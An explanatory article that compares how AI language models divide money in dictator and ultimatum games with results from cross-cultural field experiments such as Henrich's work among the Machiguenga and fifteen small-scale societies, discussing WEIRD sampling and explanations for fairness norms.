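# Testing AI fairness judgments against cross-cultural field experiments

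## What is being tested, and with which games?

Since the late 1990s, anthropologists and economists have run a small set of money-dividing experiments in villages, herding camps and cities on several continents. In the simplest, one person receives a sum and decides how much to give someone else, and the amount given differs widely between societies. Researchers now set the same tasks for large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model's judgment that a division is fair may hold for people in general, or mostly for the kind of people whose writing and opinions shaped it. Comparing the model's answers with the field results might show which.

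In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) gave eight AI models a sum to share with another participant, varying the amount, the currency and the background instructions. Most of the models centred on an even split. But when Araujo and Uhlig (2026) tried six models in a bargaining version for *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, average offers ranged from 7.5 to 67.9 percent. In *Does Culture Matter in Economic Behavior?*, Henrich (2000) reports that the Machiguenga, who farm, fish and hunt in the Peruvian Amazon, offered an anonymous fellow villager only 26 percent on average, with a little over two days' pay at stake.

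The gap between the chatbot's answer and the Machiguenga's offers is a reason to doubt the answer, since what seems obvious to everyone may be the custom of only some people, but it doesn't show that the model is wrong. The chatbot answered a question about what people should do, while the Machiguenga were deciding what to do with money in front of them, and a person can keep three quarters of a sum while believing that half would have been fairer. The few Machiguenga who did offer half told Henrich that fifty-fifty was "fair". The other player could also refuse, so an offer of a quarter is partly a guess about what that player will accept. Even if the Machiguenga do think, on reflection, that a quarter is perfectly fair, the model isn't necessarily mistaken just because its answer differs from their view.

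Psychologists ran into this problem earlier, with human subjects. In *The Weirdest People in the World?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) introduced the label WEIRD for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. They cite a count of leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007 in which 96 percent of the subjects came from Western industrialized countries, home to 12 percent of the world's population. This narrow sampling matters because their review of research on vision, reasoning, fairness and other topics repeatedly found WEIRD people near the extremes of the human range. For instance, American undergraduates are unusually prone to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, while San foragers of the Kalahari do not see it. Because the label combines five traits, a difference between WEIRD and other populations does not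 show which trait matters, and the three psychologists take no position on where the differences come from.

A language model acquires its leanings about fairness in stages. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts well how a passage continues. That text includes arguments about pay, inheritance and sharing, and published reports of the experiments described below, so the model learns the text's patterns about who should get what. Developers then have people rate the model's answers and train it further toward the answers the raters prefer, which is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Some developers also write principles for how the model should behave and use them to grade or revise its answers during training. The people who write the text, rate the answers and draft the principles all pass on some of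 their own sense of fairness. If most of them come from WEIRD populations, the model may well lean the same way.

How much each training stage contributes is still mostly guesswork. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, conjecture that several models offer more than people do because internet text often praises fairness. Araujo and Uhlig instead suspect the human ratings, because some of their models gave away well over half, which looks to them like excessive politeness from training. Both teams observed only finished models, so neither can separate the effects of the stages. The models' generosity seems to be more than a stock reply to a familiar puzzle. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, found features inside one small model, Llama-3.1-8B,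 that differ between generous and selfish play. Adjusting these features moved gifts toward half or toward nothing, depending on the direction, and also shifted the model's choices in other games that had not been used to identify the features.

### The three games

The relevant experiments are the ultimatum game, the dictator game and the third-party punishment game. *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich et al., 2010) reports field experiments with all three, run under one protocol. Players do not know whom they are playing with, and they play once, for real money. The sum to be divided, called the stake, equals one day's local wage. The examples below use a stake of $100 for convenience.

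In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers part of a stake to a responder, who accepts or rejects the offer. If the stake is $100 and the responder accepts an offer of $30, the proposer keeps $70. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, and a proposer who cared only about money and foresaw this would offer the smallest amount allowed. With a $20 stake and a minimum offer of $1, the proposer would offer $1 and keep $19.

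The dictator game removes the responder's power to reject the offer. If the first player gives away $30 of $100, the game ends with that player keeping $70. A first player who cares only about money therefore gives nothing.

The third-party punishment game adds an observer to the dictator game. The observer receives half the stake, here $50, and may spend a fifth of it, $10, to punish the divider, who then loses three times that amount. Suppose the divider gives $10 and keeps $90. If the observer doesn't punish, the divider ends with $90, the recipient with $10 and the observer with $50. If the observer punishes, the divider drops to $60 and the observer to $40, while the recipient still has $10. Punishing costs the observer money and helps none of the players, so a money-maximizing observer never does it, and a money-maximizing divider who knows this gives nothing.

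University students, the usual laboratory subjects, do not play this way. *'Economic Man' in Cross-cultural Perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) summarizes the standard findings. In the ultimatum game, students offer 40 to 45 percent on average, the most common offer is half, and responders reject offers of 20 percent about half the time. In the dictator game, the average gift is 20 to 30 percent and the most common is zero.

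The drop between the two games indicates that part of what looks like generosity in an ultimatum offer is caution. In Henrich's comparison group of graduate students in Los Angeles, who were dividing $160, some who offered half said they had considered offering less and thought most people would accept that, but wanted to be sure of their $80. Others said they offered half "to be fair". Both motives led to the same ultimatum offer. A dictator gift comes closer to measuring what someone will give up with no threat of rejection, which is one reason the field teams wanted both games.

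These figures are for ordinary stakes. The 2005 article treats the effect of larger sums as more or less settled, since raising the stake to as much as three months' income had barely changed ultimatum game results. But in a later experiment in northeast India, Steffen Andersen and colleagues (2011) varied the stake from under two hours' wages to about 1,600 hours' wages among 916 participants, a design that Polachek and colleagues reuse for their AI models. As the sums grew, proposers offered a smaller share and responders rejected low offers less often. A day's wage is near the bottom of that range, so the student averages are still a sensible comparison for the opening case, though they would be a poor one for dividing a house.

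Rejections are also informative, but they are hard to observe because people who expect refusal avoid making low offers. In the Los Angeles group, nobody offered less than 20 percent and nobody rejected an offer. The 2010 protocol therefore asks responders, before they hear the actual offer, whether they would accept each possible one, from zero upward in steps of 10 percent. Observers in the third-party game go through the same list and say which divisions they would pay to punish. The researchers reduce each player's answers to a minimum acceptable offer, which is the lowest share, up to half, at which the player stops rejecting or punishing. A player who accepts everything scores 0, and one who rejects 0 and 10 percent but accepts anything higher scores 20.

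A high score means the player is willing to pay to punish stinginess. It doesn't show that the player thinks every share above the minimum is fair, because people may accept an offer they resent. The minimum acceptable offer is also capped at half, so it leaves out refusals of overly generous offers. Henrich and colleagues note in their review of WEIRD samples that in almost half of the small-scale societies in the field projects, some players grew more willing to reject offers as they rose above an even split.

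Researchers once treated results from students as facts about humans in general. In 2000, Martin Nowak, Karen Page and Karl Sigmund built an evolutionary model of the ultimatum game. The model did not reproduce undergraduates' offers and rejections under laboratory rules, but it did once players could learn how their partners had behaved in earlier rounds. The three researchers concluded that humans evolved to be fair and to punish unfairness where reputations are at stake, and carry the habit into anonymous games. Henrich and colleagues ask what would have happened had the three been Tsimane, forager-gardeners of lowland Bolivia, with only Tsimane data to explain. The first version of the model predicted the low offers and few rejections seen among the Tsimane, so they would have seen no need to add reputation. Neither data set alone would have revealed the mistake, and anyone who checks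 a language model's idea of fairness only against American students faces the same problem.

### Judgment, prediction and advice

The chatbot's "half each" could answer any of three questions, and whether it is a good answer depends on which one the user meant.

One possible request is for the model's own judgment of what split is fair. An even split is easy to defend without knowing anything about Peru, because nobody has mentioned a difference in effort, need or prior claim that would be a reason to favour either stranger. A critic has to argue with that reasoning. A list of offers from the Amazon cannot refute it, although the offers might suggest that it leaves out something other people care about, such as whose luck it was to receive the money.

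A user might instead want a prediction of what a Machiguenga proposer would offer. Half would then be the wrong answer, because the average offer was 26 percent and the most common was 15 percent. A really good answer would also describe the spread, since a few people did offer half.

Advice is harder to work out because it depends on what the person wants and how others nearby will react. For example, a Machiguenga proposer may want to take home as much money as possible. Responders there rejected one of the ten offers below 20 percent. If nine in ten such offers are accepted, offering 15 percent earns the proposer about 76 percent of the stake on average (0.9 × 85), compared with 50 percent for an even split. Ten offers are too few to estimate the rate reliably, but the gap is wide. Among students who refuse a 20 percent offer half the time, that offer would earn the same proposer 40 percent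 on average (0.5 × 80), so an even split, which almost everyone accepts, would earn more. A proposer who cared about the other player's welfare, or about being thought decent, would need different advice in both places.

At least some models respond differently when the question changes. Araujo and Uhlig compared models deciding for themselves with models helping a person decide. By their estimates, the larger of two Llama models offered about 92 percent of a $10 stake when playing for itself against another AI, but recommended offering about 20 percent when a human proposer asked for help. Polachek and colleagues added a sentence telling their models to decide as a human would, which moves the task closer to predicting human choices, and offers rose in seven of the ten models. Most of those seven were already offering more than the people in the Indian experiment, so the economists attributed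 the change to sensitivity to wording and saw little sign that the models could predict how humans play.

A model's move in a game is hard to interpret. The model has no use for the money, so it loses nothing by giving it away, and an even split might reflect a judgment about fairness or merely repeat what players do in published experiments. Araujo and Uhlig looked for such copying in the reasons their models gave and found little, though a model's stated reasons are weak evidence of what produced its answer.

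Asking for the judgment directly avoids part of this trouble. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) cast models as one of four pirates dividing a treasure and asked them the questions that 150 people had already answered. In some versions they asked whether the pirate's share was acceptable, and in others whether the pirate would keep it or swap with a crewmate. When every pirate's share was visible, three of the models tended to answer the first question with written reasoning based on a standard of fairness, such as a quarter of the total value for each pirate or a division in which no pirate envies another. When offered a swap, they tended to calculate what they themselves stood to gain.

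## How differently do societies divide money?

The first ultimatum game in the Amazon grew out of a graduate seminar. In *Introduction, Project History, and Guide to the Volume*, Ensminger and Henrich recall that in early 1995 the anthropologist Robert Boyd told his students at the University of California, Los Angeles, about economists' findings from the game. Henrich, one of those students, was already working with the Machiguenga and trying to understand why they cooperated so little outside the family. He ran the game in the village of Camisea in the summer of 1995, although the 2005 article on the later project dates the result to 1996. Before he left, he and Boyd both expected the Machiguenga to play much like everyone else.

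Average offers in the ultimatum game were 44 or 45 percent in Pittsburgh, Tokyo, Tucson and Yogyakarta. Of the earlier groups that Henrich lists, only Jerusalem's fell well short, at 36 percent. When the Machiguenga offered an average of 26 percent and rejected almost no offers, he worried that he had run the experiment badly. The game had been hard to explain. He read from a script in Spanish, which is a second language in Camisea, and a bilingual schoolteacher explained it again in Machiguenga. Each player then had to answer two practice questions correctly. Several people still couldn't answer them after more than half an hour, and Henrich left them out. To check his result, he repeated the procedure with 15 pairs of UCLA graduate students, using the same instructions and examples and a stake worth about the same number of days' pay. They offered 48 percent on average.

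The interviews also suggested that the low offers did not come from misunderstanding the game. Several Machiguenga responders told Henrich that they would take any amount, whatever the proposer kept. They seemed to think it was bad luck to be the responder, and did not feel cheated. The few proposers who offered half all had unusually close contact with Westerners, especially missionaries, and were sure their neighbours would have accepted less.

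Henrich went back the next summer with Natalie Smith and tried a different game. Four people could each take money from a shared pot, and the experimenters then increased whatever remained by half and divided it equally. The group earned the most if nobody took anything, but each person earned more by taking the maximum. On average, the Machiguenga left 22 percent of what they could have taken, compared with 43 percent for University of Michigan students under the same rules.

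### Fifteen small-scale societies

All this came from one small population, which might have been unusual. Boyd and Henrich got funding from a MacArthur Foundation research network and wrote to anthropologists who already had field sites. Twelve field researchers ran the ultimatum game with 564 pairs in 15 small-scale societies across 12 countries, for stakes of at least a day's local wage. They followed guidelines rather than a fixed protocol, so procedures varied between sites. Ensminger and Henrich later called this a mistake, though probably a necessary one, since nobody yet knew whether such experiments were feasible in remote villages.

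The table shows the results Henrich and colleagues published for nine of the societies. Where two offers were especially common, the more frequent one is listed first.

| Society | Pairs | Mean offer | Most common offer | Rejections | Rejections of offers of 20% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera (whale hunters, Indonesia) | 19 | 57% | 50% | 4 of 20* | 3 of 8* |
| Aché (gardeners and foragers, Paraguay) | 51 | 48% | 40% | 0 of 51 | 0 of 2 |
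| Orma (herders, Kenya) | 56 | 44% | 50% | 2 of 56 | no such offers |
| Au (foragers and gardeners, Papua New Guinea) | 30 | 43% | 30% | 8 of 30 | 1 of 1 |
| Gnau (foragers and gardeners, Papua New Guinea) | 25 | 38% | 40% | 10 of 25 | 3 of 6 |
| Tsimane (forager-gardeners, Bolivia) | 70 | 37% | 50%, then 30% | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
| Hadza (foragers, Tanzania) | 55 | 33% | 20%, then 50% | 13 of 55 | 9 of 21 |
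| Machiguenga (gardeners, Peru) | 21 | 26% | 15%, then 25% | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |
| Quichua (gardeners, Ecuador) | 15 | 25% | 25% | 0 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

*In Lamalera the researcher replaced the real offers with invented ones of 10 to 50 percent, so these rejections don't show how people there respond to the offers their neighbours actually make.

Henrich and colleagues report inconsistent figures for two societies. Lamalera's mean offer is 57 percent in their table and 58 percent in their text. For the Aché, they list 40 percent as the most common offer, made by 22 percent of proposers, but also write that 79 percent of proposers offered either 40 percent or half. The two Aché statements cannot both be true, though either way most offers were close to an even split.

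Average offers in small-scale societies range from about 25 to 58 percent, while those in industrialized societies usually fall between 40 and 50 percent. Some small-scale societies offer less than students do, and others offer more.

Most of the variation in individual offers is between people in the same society, and a proposer's society accounts for only about 12 percent of the variance. The Hadza mean of 33 percent, for example, combines a large group offering 20 percent with another offering half. A model that predicted a third for every Hadza proposer would therefore be wrong about most of them, even though it matched the average.

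A whole society may not be the right unit of comparison. Hadza in the largest camp offered 40 percent on average, and those in the four smaller camps offered 27 percent, although people move between camps all the time. In one part of Ecuador, the Achuar and Quichua live together and often intermarry, yet Achuar proposers offered 43 percent and Quichua proposers 25 percent. The researcher there, John Patton, paired players at random across the two groups, so both sets of proposers faced the same chance of rejection. But the Torguud and Kazakh herders of Mongolia averaged 35 and 36 percent, even though Henrich and colleagues describe deep cultural and historical differences between them (there were only ten pairs in each group).

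### Who refuses, and what they refuse

Responders differed at least as much as proposers. The Tsimane rejected none of 70 offers, although nearly half were 30 percent of the stake or less. Quichua responders also accepted every offer, including many low ones. The Aché rejected none of 51 offers, but this is much less informative because almost none of those offers were low. Hadza responders rejected 24 percent of all offers and 43 percent of those at or below 20 percent of the stake. Pittsburgh students rejected offers more often than most groups in the project, but less often than the Hadza.

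In the table, average offers among the Hadza and the Tsimane differ by only four percentage points. But Tsimane responders would probably accept an offer of 20 percent, while Hadza responders might reject it and leave the proposer with nothing. Checking an AI model only against average offers would miss this difference.

The Au rejected more than a quarter of the offers they received and the Gnau two fifths. This was mostly not because the offers were small, since only one of the eight Au rejections and three of the ten Gnau rejections were of offers of 20 percent or less. Many proposers in both societies offered more than half, and responders rejected these offers about as often as offers below half, which they would have no reason to do if they objected only to getting too little.

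Henrich and colleagues see a parallel with gift-giving in Au and Gnau villages and elsewhere in Melanesia, where people compete for status by giving. Anyone who accepts a gift, even an unsolicited one, is strongly obliged to repay it. The giver may demand repayment at an awkward moment or ask for something unwelcome, such as political support, and the receiver ranks below the giver until the debt is repaid. People therefore often refuse very large gifts. Players who grew up with these expectations might well bring them to a one-off game with an anonymous partner, even though that partner can never collect. This interpretation is plausible, but it was made after the fact, and no one varied the sense of obligation to see whether the refusals changed.

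The researchers also suggest that refusing generous offers may be less peculiar to New Guinea than it appears, and that the unusual thing about the Au and Gnau is their willingness to offer more than half. In the first project, most responders reacted only to the offer they received, so refusals of generous offers could appear only where somebody had made one. When researchers later asked responders about every possible offer, such refusals appeared in almost half of the small-scale societies, which fits the suggestion well.

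### The second project

Ensminger and Henrich organized a second round of fieldwork in 2003 and 2004 with a protocol that every site had to follow. Players received instructions individually, in the local language, and had to work through two test cases in a row correctly before playing. Henrich and the new team published the results from 2,148 people in 15 populations in 2010. The Au, Hadza, Orma and Tsimane had also taken part in the first project, but most of the other populations were new. Besides small-scale societies, the sample included workers in Accra, the capital of Ghana, and adults in rural Missouri.

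Mean offers ranged from 26 to 47 percent in the dictator game, from 25 to 51 percent in the ultimatum game, and from 20 to 43 percent in the third-party punishment game. The next table draws on the averages for each population in the supplement to the article by Henrich and his co-authors. All figures are percentages of the stake, and a dash marks a game the researchers did not run in that population.

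| Population | Dictator offer | Ultimatum offer | Third-party game offer | Minimum acceptable offer, ultimatum | Minimum acceptable offer, third-party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanquianga (fishers, Colombia) | 47 | 48 | 43 | 12 | 24 |
| Rural Missouri | 47 | 48 | – | 28 | – |
| Accra (wage workers, Ghana) | 42 | 44 | 28 | 13 | 28 |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 41 | 44 | 33 | 20 | 31 |
| Sursurunga (gardeners, Papua New Guinea) | 41 | 51 | 37 | 25 | 10 |
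| Yasawa (gardeners and fishers, Fiji) | 35 | 40 | 27 | 7 | 4 |
| Maragoli (farmers, Kenya) | 35 | 25 | 34 | 30 | 33 |
| Gusii (farmers, Kenya) | 33 | 40 | 36 | 38 | 41 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 26 | 26 | 26 | 17 | 8 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 26 | 27 | 20 | 7 | 4 |

Students offer much more in the ultimatum game than they give in the dictator game, but this gap nearly disappears in these populations. Across the whole project, the average was 37 percent in the dictator game and 39 percent in the ultimatum game. The Missouri adults gave almost half in both, so the contrast is not simply between Americans and other people. Students seem to be unusual even within their own country, which makes them a questionable proxy for WEIRD populations.

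Contrary to expectation, the threat of punishment by an observer lowered offers, if anything. Offers were lower in the third-party game than in the plain dictator game in nine of the twelve populations that played both. Henrich and his co-authors leave the reason open.

Willingness to punish varied even more than willingness to give. Average minimum acceptable offers in the ultimatum game ran from 6 percent among the Samburu, who are Kenyan herders, to 38 percent among the Gusii. Societies that gave more did not always punish more. Henrich and Henrich report in *Fairness Without Punishment* that Yasawan villagers offered 40 percent on average in the ultimatum game, though most would have accepted an offer of zero, and that they punished much less than American undergraduates who played the same games. Yasawans can hardly be sharing because they accurately expect low offers to be rejected.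 Among the Maragoli, the average offer of 25 percent was lower than the average minimum that responders demanded, so many proposers could expect to earn nothing from the game.

The 2010 team considers its ultimatum results a replication at four individual sites. It also found again that offers rise with market integration, the extent to which a community depends on buying and selling. The Au offered 44 percent on average, compared with 43 percent earlier. Their high offers had seemed so odd that the team added another New Guinea society, the Sursurunga, who offered 51 percent on average, the highest in the project.

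The two projects agree less closely on the Hadza and Tsimane. Hadza offers fell from 33 to 26 percent and Tsimane offers from 37 to 27 percent. The Hadza ranked near the bottom both times, but the Tsimane fell from ninth of 15 societies to third from the bottom. The Tsimane drop is larger than chance would usually produce with 70 proposers in the first project and 36 in the second. The choice of communities may be part of the reason. The new Hadza figure is very close to the 27 percent from the smaller camps in the first project, and the best predictor of a Tsimane player's offer in that project was the player's village. The rules had also changed, and responders in the second project decided on every possible offer in advance. Neither Tsimane figure is therefore definitive, and it would be unwise to mark a prediction wrong for missing one by a few points.

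### What the societies have in common

None of these societies played the way pure self-interest predicts. Responders came close in about half of the societies in the first project, where they rejected fewer than 5 percent of offers, but proposers did not come close in any society.

Proposers who want only money might still avoid low offers if they expect them to be refused. Henrich and colleagues therefore calculated which offer would have earned proposers the most on average, given how responders in each society behaved. They couldn't do this for the Tsimane, Aché, Quichua and Kazakhs, who refused nothing, or for the Au and Gnau, whose refusals didn't decline as offers grew. In every remaining society, the average offer was above the money-maximizing one. The difference was statistically clear in about half of them, while the Hadza and the Sangu farmers of Tanzania came close to maximizing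 their income.

A cautious proposer might still offer more to make acceptance certain. Suppose that responders always accept 40 percent and accept 10 percent two times in three. Both offers leave the proposer with 60 percent of the stake on average, but only the higher one guarantees it. However, proposers would have to be absurdly cautious to make the offers observed. Even among the Shona farmers of Zimbabwe, whose offers require the least caution, a proposer would have to value an even chance of winning $9 at no more than a certain four cents. Direct tests with gambles also suggest that caution doesn't explain the offers. The Mapuche of Chile and the Sangu liked risk, and how much a person liked it did not predict that person's offer.

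Pessimism about refusals is a better explanation. Proposers didn't know how often their neighbours would refuse, so Henrich and colleagues resampled the data 1,000 times to see how high the risk might reasonably have looked. In several societies, the average offer was just above the best offer under the most pessimistic estimate: 26 versus 25 percent for the Machiguenga, and 43 versus 40 percent for the Orma. It is as if proposers had guessed the highest offer that anyone might refuse and then offered slightly more. The fit is poor for the Achuar, at 42 versus 30 percent.

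So selfish players who were pessimistic about refusals could have made many of the ultimatum offers, but selfishness can't explain the dictator gifts, because the recipient cannot refuse. In the first project's dictator games, the Hadza gave 20 percent, the Orma 31 and the Tsimane 32. Few or none of them gave nothing, which is the most common choice among students. Games with a common fund also provide evidence against pure selfishness. Average contributions ranged from 22 percent among the Machiguenga to 65 percent among the Aché, and in every society except the Machiguenga no more than 5 percent of players contributed nothing. A large share of students usually contribute nothing, so by this measure they are the more selfish group.

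### Children in seven societies

Adults have had decades to learn what their neighbours expect, so Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015), in *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, looked for the age at which children in different societies begin to diverge. They tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in the United States, Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal and Uganda. An experimenter divided sweets or other small treats between two children sitting face to face. One child, the decider, could accept the division or refuse it and leave both with nothing. Some divisions gave each child one treat. Others gave the decider one and the partner four, or the decider four and the partner one.

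The psychologists compared how often children refused the unequal divisions with how often they refused the equal ones, to separate a dislike of inequality from a general habit of refusing. In all seven societies, children came to refuse the division that left them with less. American and Canadian children did so by the age of four to six, and Maya children in Mexico only by about ten. A tendency to refuse the division that left them with more appeared only in the United States, Canada and Uganda, and it developed several years later than the first.

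In the universal result, a child turns down one treat so that a partner won't get four. Blake and colleagues think the child could be objecting to unfairness or could simply dislike being outdone. Giving up four treats because the partner would get only one is better evidence of concern for someone else, though they note that an older child might also do it to protect a reputation as a good partner.

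The Ugandan results do not fit a simple division between WEIRD children and the rest. Blake and colleagues note that Western teachers and researchers often visited the schools where they recruited there, and may have passed on their own norms. That would resemble what Henrich noticed about the Machiguenga who offered half, but Blake and colleagues did not test it, and they accept that Ugandan children may have had reasons of their own. Testing children elsewhere in Uganda, with a similar culture but different schools, would help show which explanation is right.

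The children in India, Mexico, Peru and Senegal who did not refuse an advantage might also start to do so in later adolescence or adulthood. Blake and colleagues tested no foragers, herders or forest gardeners, so their experiment doesn't show whether Tsimane or Machiguenga children would refuse a single treat when the adults around them accept almost any offer of money.

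## What explains the differences between societies?

Before the first field project began, Henrich and colleagues suspected that the way people make a living affects how they divide money. They expected offers to vary with how much a society trades, how politically complex it is and how much its families depend on outsiders. To test this, they had to score 15 societies on each point, though no member of the team knew all 15 firsthand.

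The field researchers got most of their scores by lining up to rank the societies they had studied. They first discussed at length what each ranking should measure. Each researcher then stood in line for one society, compared it with the societies of the people on either side, and swapped places if the order looked wrong. They continued until nobody needed to move.

One ranking was for payoffs to cooperation, meaning how much people's livelihoods depend on working with others outside the immediate family. Lamalera ranked highest because whaling there takes large crews of unrelated people. The Machiguenga and Tsimane ranked near the bottom because each family provides almost entirely for itself. Another ranking was for market integration. The Orma ranked high because they often trade livestock and work for wages, and the Hadza ranked low because their lives would change little if markets disappeared.

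Market integration was hard to separate from other features of a society. Its ranking correlated above 0.9 with political complexity and with the importance of dealings between strangers, and at 0.73 with settlement size. The team therefore averaged the ranks for market integration, complexity and settlement size into a single index. A high score indicates a society that is larger and more centralized as well as more commercial. Payoffs to cooperation barely correlated with market integration (0.04), so the team treated them as a separate influence.

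Together, the two indices account for about 47 percent of the variance in mean ultimatum offers between societies. The fitted equation starts at 26.1 percent of the stake and adds 2.1 points for each step in payoffs to cooperation and 1.2 for each step in the market index. Lamalera scores 7 on payoffs to cooperation and 9 on the market index, so its predicted mean offer is about 52 percent; the actual mean was 57. The Machiguenga score 1 and 4.5, so their predicted mean is about 34 percent; the actual mean was 26.

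Researchers who knew how generous the people they studied had been might have let that influence their rankings. However, the team ranked the societies before analysing the data, and swapping any two neighbouring ranks made little difference to the result. As a further check on the ranking for political complexity, Henrich, who knew the results, and Allen Johnson, an anthropologist who did not, ranked the societies separately. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.9.

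Differences between researchers could also be mistaken for differences between societies, since most field sites had their own researcher. But Henrich used the same procedure with the Machiguenga, the Mapuche and the students in Los Angeles, and their average offers still differed by up to 22 points. The team could not entirely rule out experimenter influence, but it can hardly explain a difference that large.

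### Food purchases, religion and community size

For the second project, Henrich and his new co-authors replaced the line-up with a measurement. They estimated the share of each household's calories that came from the market rather than from its own farming, hunting or fishing, and averaged the shares within each community. The Hadza bought none of their food, the Tsimane bought 7 percent, the Orma bought 72 percent, and the people sampled in Accra and Missouri bought all of it.

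Across the 15 populations, the share of food bought correlated at 0.72 with the mean dictator offer, so it accounts for about half of the variance between those means. With so few populations, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.4 to nearly 1. This result is still more informative than the earlier one, because fear of refusal may have raised ultimatum offers in market societies but can't have raised dictator offers. The team also checked whether the threat of punishment explained offers in the other two games, and the link with markets stayed the same when they added each population's average minimum acceptable offer to the analysis.

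The team also asked participants about their religion. Christianity and Islam might encourage fair treatment of strangers, for example through fear of hell or through rituals that bind people who are not kin. The next table shows the team's estimates of how much higher offers are, in percentage points of the stake, among people who buy all their food and among people who belong to one of these religions. The estimates adjust for age, sex, education, income, wealth, household size and community size.

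| Game | Buying all food instead of none | World religion instead of a local one or none | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 17 | 6 | 23 |
| Ultimatum | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Third-party punishment | 11 | less than 1 | 11 |

A predicted change of 23 points in the dictator game is as large as the gap between the least and most generous populations. However, the Hadza were the only population that bought no food and reported no world religion, so the low end of this comparison depends heavily on them.

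The religious part of the prediction is also fragile. About 89 percent of participants were Christian or Muslim, and the rest were concentrated in a few populations. When the team controlled for each population's continent, in case neighbouring peoples share a cultural history, the effect of religion on offers disappeared, while the effect of markets remained. An analysis of the African populations alone broadly confirmed the original results, but the team calls any conclusion about religion tentative.

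People in larger communities were more willing to punish. In a village of 50 people, everyone soon hears who behaved badly and can stop helping that person at no loss to themselves. Gossip works less well in a town of several thousand, so maintaining fair treatment there requires more people who are willing to punish even at a loss to themselves. Consistent with this reasoning, the most common minimum acceptable offer in the model rises from zero in a community of 50 to half the stake in a community of 5,000, with everything else held at its average. The effect remained after allowing for differences between continents. Market integration showed no consistent link with punishment.

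Not every population fits the model. Gusii communities averaged about 4,000 people and had the highest minimum acceptable offer in the ultimatum game, while Yasawan villages averaged about 100 people and had one of the lowest. But the Samburu lived in communities of about 2,000 and had the lowest of all. Only the Gusii and the Maragoli had larger average communities than the Samburu, so the evidence about very large communities comes mainly from two Kenyan farming peoples.

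### Norms for strangers or instincts for small groups

Henrich and his co-authors explain these patterns by the growth of shared norms for dealing with strangers. For most of human history, trade beyond one's own group was dangerous, and people relied on kin and long-standing partners. Markets work much better when people who may never meet again can expect fair treatment from each other. Communities that developed norms of fair dealing prospered, and the norms spread as those communities conquered or absorbed others, or as others imitated them. Children who grow up with such norms come to value fairness for its own sake, and as adults they deal fairly even when nobody is checking.

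On this account, players follow their community's rules for dealing with people they have no lasting tie to. The games use cash, which people associate with trade, and players know nothing about their partner that would lead them to treat that person as a relative or friend. A low offer from a Hadza forager therefore needn't mean that the Hadza are selfish in general. They share meat widely in camp, but they may have no rule that calls for generosity to strangers.

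The rival explanation is that fairness began in small ancestral groups, where people met repeatedly, and that reactions that were useful there carry over to strangers in a one-off game. Nowak, Page and Sigmund drew a similar conclusion from their model.

The second project found that people who still live in small communities were broadly less generous to anonymous partners than city dwellers, and less ready to punish. If misplaced instinct were the full explanation, they should be at least as generous and at least as ready to punish. Misplaced instinct also doesn't obviously explain why offers rise with the share of food that people buy.

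In a commentary on Henrich and colleagues' article, Terence Burnham and Robert Kurzban defend a subtler version of the rival view. They compare players to herring gulls, which choose eggs well in nature but badly when researchers supply artificial ones. Human generosity may similarly respond to cues that someone is watching. They cite one experiment in which the presence of eyes raised contributions to a common fund by 29 percent, and another in which eyespots raised dictator gifts by 32 percent. They also point out that researchers can't randomly assign people to cultures, so comparing societies gives little evidence about which mental mechanism produces an offer.

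I think both sides can be partly right here.

Evolved reactions may supply the motives, while local experience determines when people act on them. Christophe Heintz makes a similar proposal in another commentary on the same article. He suggests that people learn rules of thumb for building a good reputation, suited to the dealings common where they live, and keep using them in the games out of habit. His account and the norm account both predict differences between societies, so we cannot choose between them from average offers alone. The field results do count against the simpler view that everyone has the same instinct for fairness and applies it to strangers in the same way.

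### Does trade make people fairer?

The correlation with markets does not show that trade makes people fairer. Communities that already treat strangers well may find it easier to trade, or something else, such as contact with a national government, may encourage both. Henrich and colleagues state that they cannot tell which causes which. To find out, they would need a change in market access unrelated to people's existing attitudes. The nearest substitute was geography, and they found that Tsimane, Au and Gnau players who lived closer to market opportunities did not make different offers from those who lived farther away.

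Within a society, the people most involved in the market mostly don't make the highest offers, although one would expect them to if buying and selling taught people to be fair. Wage work had no significant relation to ultimatum offers in six of the societies in the first project. Among the Orma, people who did some wage work offered more, and Machiguenga who planted more land with crops for sale may have done so too. Among the Au, however, people who planted more land with food for their own use offered more.

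Supporters of the norm account can reply that norms belong to communities. A woman who never sells anything still grows up among neighbours who do, and learns what they expect. That is reasonable, but it means much of the evidence for the theory has to come from comparing a small number of populations.

New Guinea is the clearest exception. The Au bought only 1 percent of their food, yet their dictator offers averaged 41 percent, far above those of the Hadza and Tsimane. The Sursurunga offered just as much and bought 24 percent of their food. The correlation between markets and dictator offers rises from 0.72 to 0.84 without the Au, or to 0.76 without the Sursurunga instead. The team had a fair reason to try leaving out each people, since it had deliberately oversampled New Guinea, but this does not explain why either made such large offers. Evidently people can make large offers to strangers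 without buying much food.

### Parallels with everyday life

Local customs may explain differences that the general measures do not. In New Guinea, the obligations that come with gifts could account for both the large offers and the refusals. Aché hunters in Paraguay often leave their kill outside the camp for others to find, to avoid seeming boastful, and take no share when the other households divide the meat equally. Most Aché offers in the ultimatum game were close to half. In Lamalera, a designated person cuts up each whale and gives set portions to the crew, the sailmaker and other members of the community. The stake there was worth ten days' wages, so players may have felt they were dividing something like a whale.

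The Hadza also share meat, but much less willingly. Some hunters wait outside camp until dark to smuggle meat into their shelters, and people share largely because they fear gossip and exclusion. In the game, many Hadza made low offers, and many others refused such offers. The Aché and the Hadza both have a foraging tradition, so the contrast suggests customs around food matter more than how people obtain it.

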